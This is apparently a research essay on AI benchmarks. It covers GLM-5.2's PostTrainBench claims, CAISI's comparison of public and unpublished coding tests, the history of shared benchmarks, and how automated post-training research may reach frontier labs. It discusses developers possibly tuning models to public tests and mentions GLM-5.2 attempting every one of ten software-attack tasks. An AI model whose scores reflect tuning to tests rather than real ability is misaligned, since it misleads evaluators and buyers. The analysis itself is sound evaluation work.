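Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, the company promoted it as the highest-ranked open model on PostTrainBench and two other tests of long coding tasks. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives GLM-5.2's PostTrainBench score as 34.3%, compared with 34.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 30.7% for Claude Fable 5. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Mowshowitz wrote that Fable and GPT-5.5 struggled on PostTrainBench and that he didn't know why.

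One possible explanation is that Z.ai had prepared its model for public tests more than its competitors had. In the opinion of the AI researcher Herbie Bradley, closed labs also tune their models to public tests, but keep stricter internal ones. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the internal tests. If Bradley is right, a closed lab is more likely to notice when a higher public score does not reflect a better model.

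CAISI's assessment allows a partial check, because it includes a public programming test and one that CAISI has not published. In the unpublished test, PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language. The last two columns compare odds, the ratio of success to failure, because percentage points can mislead when one test is much harder than another.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (secret) | Odds relative to GLM-5.2, public test | Odds relative to GLM-5.2, secret test |
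|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 2.8 | 5.6 |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were much further ahead of GLM-5.2 on the secret test than on SWE-bench Verified. This is only weak evidence that Z.ai tuned its model more heavily to public tests, because Opus 4.8 had the same relative lead on both. The two tests also measure different skills, and faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified may hold down the best models' scores.

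CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 suggests that buyers should be cautious about developers' own claims. Z.ai had placed the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding. CAISI judged it probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had created and kept uncontaminated.

None of this shows what the PostTrainBench result meant, because CAISI did not run that benchmark. A tester could find out by giving the same agents new small models and unpublished target tests. If GLM-5.2 kept its lead, that would show it is good at post-training, but if it fell behind, it had probably learned habits that suit the seven public tests in PostTrainBench.

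Even tuning an agent narrowly for PostTrainBench might matter, because the agent practices finding data, running experiments and training models, and some of that skill may also apply to larger models. Tuning an agent for a trivia test would be much less risky.

### Why researchers need a shared test

Academic groups have the least choice about using public benchmarks. They rarely have a product with many users, and a private test would be of little use to them because other researchers could not compare results on it. A good public score helps them publish papers, which help them win grants and jobs.

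The custom began with a funding problem. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) write that early AI researchers made promises that were hard to check. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. After years of disappointment, DARPA adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework in the late 1980s. Researchers all got the same data and precisely defined problem, and were scored on examples they had not seen.

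Beating the best previous score on a relevant benchmark has since become the main way to justify a new method, a custom that Freiesleben and Zezulka call the "iron rule" of machine learning. They cite protein structure prediction as a success. A regular competition has tested methods on that problem since 1994, and two researchers shared in a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models that did far better than all earlier ones. This example shows that real scientific progress can accompany competition on a shared test, but not how soon that progress would have come without the competition.

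In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues found that machine-learning research communities concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020, and that a small number of elite institutions had introduced many of the popular ones. The study predates the current industry, but if the pattern still holds, most new academic benchmarks influence few people, while the rare successful one influences many. Benchmarks from famous universities are probably more likely to succeed.

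Academic researchers and product teams have also used benchmarks differently. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or decided not to. Academics generally thought public benchmarks were suitable for measuring research progress. People who worked on products or policy often found benchmarks, even ones they had developed themselves, inadequate for important decisions.

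More recent interviews with five people who had developed safety benchmarks support the same conclusion (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Between Rigor and Reality*). Those working in industry evaluated the safety of their own models using deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, user logs and user feedback, rather than published benchmarks. One participant had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether other developers had adopted it, which suggests that even a benchmark's makers may not know what effect it has had. Because the participants were so few and worked on subjects such as mental health and bias, the interviews provide little evidence about benchmarks for coding or research.

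PostTrainBench shows more clearly how quickly a public benchmark can attract research. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that, within eight months of the benchmark's release, several groups had built systems that raised agents' scores on it. DataMaster records different attempts to improve the training data and shares findings between them. AutoTrainess splits the work into explicit stages, including planning, data preparation and training. ANDES creates new training data and uses diagnostic reports to decide what to create next.

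The earlier systems improved the software around an agent, but RSI-Dojo (RSI stands for "recursive self-improvement") generates large numbers of post-training tasks so that developers can train the skill into the model itself. The benchmark has thus helped to define a line of research on automating AI development.

The test is also cheap enough for a university to run. Researchers tested another system, *TrainExplorer* (2026), under PostTrainBench's official rules, with four small models and seven target tests. That makes 28 runs of ten hours each, or 280 GPU-hours. Vijay and colleagues put the rent for a suitable GPU at $2 to $4 an hour, so a full evaluation costs between $560 and $1,120, plus the cost of using the agent. Because everyone works under the same limits, the TrainExplorer researchers could compare their system directly with ANDES and AutoTrainess.

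Some of these groups would have worked on automated AI research anyway, since it was already a popular subject and the frontier labs were openly pursuing it. Without PostTrainBench, they might have used another test, or each made their own and been unable to compare results. But academic groups have few other signals about what to work on, so a successful benchmark probably influences their research more than that of companies with customers.

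### Whether the progress reaches frontier labs

A benchmark could greatly speed up these other developers without making the best models in the world much better. Suppose frontier labs do 80% of the work on some ability and a new benchmark makes them 2% more productive at it. Other developers do the remaining 20% and become 15% more productive. These figures are invented. The total gain is

0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 15% = 1.6% + 3.0% = 4.6%

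About two thirds of it comes from the other developers. But the frontier labs' own pace rises by only 2% unless they can use what the others discover.

Let *s* be the share of other developers' work that frontier labs use. If none of that work duplicates their own, their pace rises by

(1.6 + 3*s*) / (80 + 20*s*)

The last column gives the time the frontier labs save on what would have been a year's progress.

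| Share of others' work that frontier labs use | Increase in frontier labs' pace | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 7 days |
| 10% | 2.3% | 8 days |
| 50% | 3.4% | 12 days |
| All | 4.6% | 16 days |

In this example, the effect on the frontier more than doubles if all the work spreads, but hardly changes if only a tenth of it does. The fourth premise therefore depends partly on how much of the work spreads.

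Techniques clearly spread between open developers, who publish their methods. DeepSeek popularised GRPO, a training method in which a model attempts the same problem several times and learns from how the attempts compare. Alibaba used it for Qwen3, and Cisco used it for Antares. Z.ai adopted another DeepSeek technique, which reduces the computation needed to process long documents by having the model attend only to the most relevant parts. DeepSeek used 943.7 billion training tokens to adapt a model to this technique, but Z.ai needed only 20 billion, about 2% as many.

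Frontier labs can read the same papers, but they publish little about how they train their models, so outsiders rarely know which ideas they have adopted. Some ideas that work on a model with 3 billion parameters may fail on a much larger one, and a frontier lab may already have discovered others independently. Smaller developers also use frontier labs' models in their own work. Cisco trained Antares partly on reasoning written by an open-weight OpenAI model, and Z.ai used Claude to grade websites. When smaller developers mainly catch up with what frontier labs can already do, those labs learn little from their progress.

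Researchers can also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Three of Antares's developers are affiliated with both Yale University and Cisco, which suggests that researchers can move easily between academic and commercial work. A student who spends a year improving scores on PostTrainBench might later join a frontier lab and bring unpublished methods. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. The lab might have hired the same student without the benchmark, in which case the benchmark would have changed only what the student knew.

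Competition from smaller developers could affect frontier labs even if the labs learn nothing from them. In the model by Raman and colleagues, the pressure to improve is greatest when rivals are close. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall abilities in June 2026 were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. A six-month lead gives a frontier lab some protection, but open models can be much closer on particular tasks, as Antares-3B was to GPT-5.5. Cheap rivals might push frontier labs to improve faster, but they might also take customers, leaving the labs less money for chips and staff.

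Many people who worry about acceleration are concerned about more than the pace of the best models. In the invented example, open-weight developers would make 1.15 years' progress in a year while frontier labs made 1.02. If both groups normally advanced at the same speed, a six-month gap between them would shrink to about four and a half months. Dangerous abilities would become available sooner in models whose safeguards users can remove. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and the model refused none of them.
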